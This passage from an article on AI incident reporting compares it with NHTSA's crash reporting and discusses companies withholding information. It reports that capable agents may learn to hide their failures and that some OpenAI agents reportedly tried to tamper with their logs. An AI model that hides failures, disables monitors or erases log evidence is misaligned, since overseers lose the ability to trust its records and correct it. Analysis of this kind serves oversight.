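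Wei and Heim also warn that a reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because companies that fear fines withhold information. NHTSA's system tries to do both. Tesla redacts almost everything it files there, and an AI lab could easily do the same with its own incident reports.

The most serious objection is that agents may stop producing visible small failures. One of the investigators of the July attack called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Unlike a car, a more capable agent might get better at hiding its failures, and its record would then improve as the danger grew. None of the agents in METR's 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, but according to Greenblatt, some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their logs in July.
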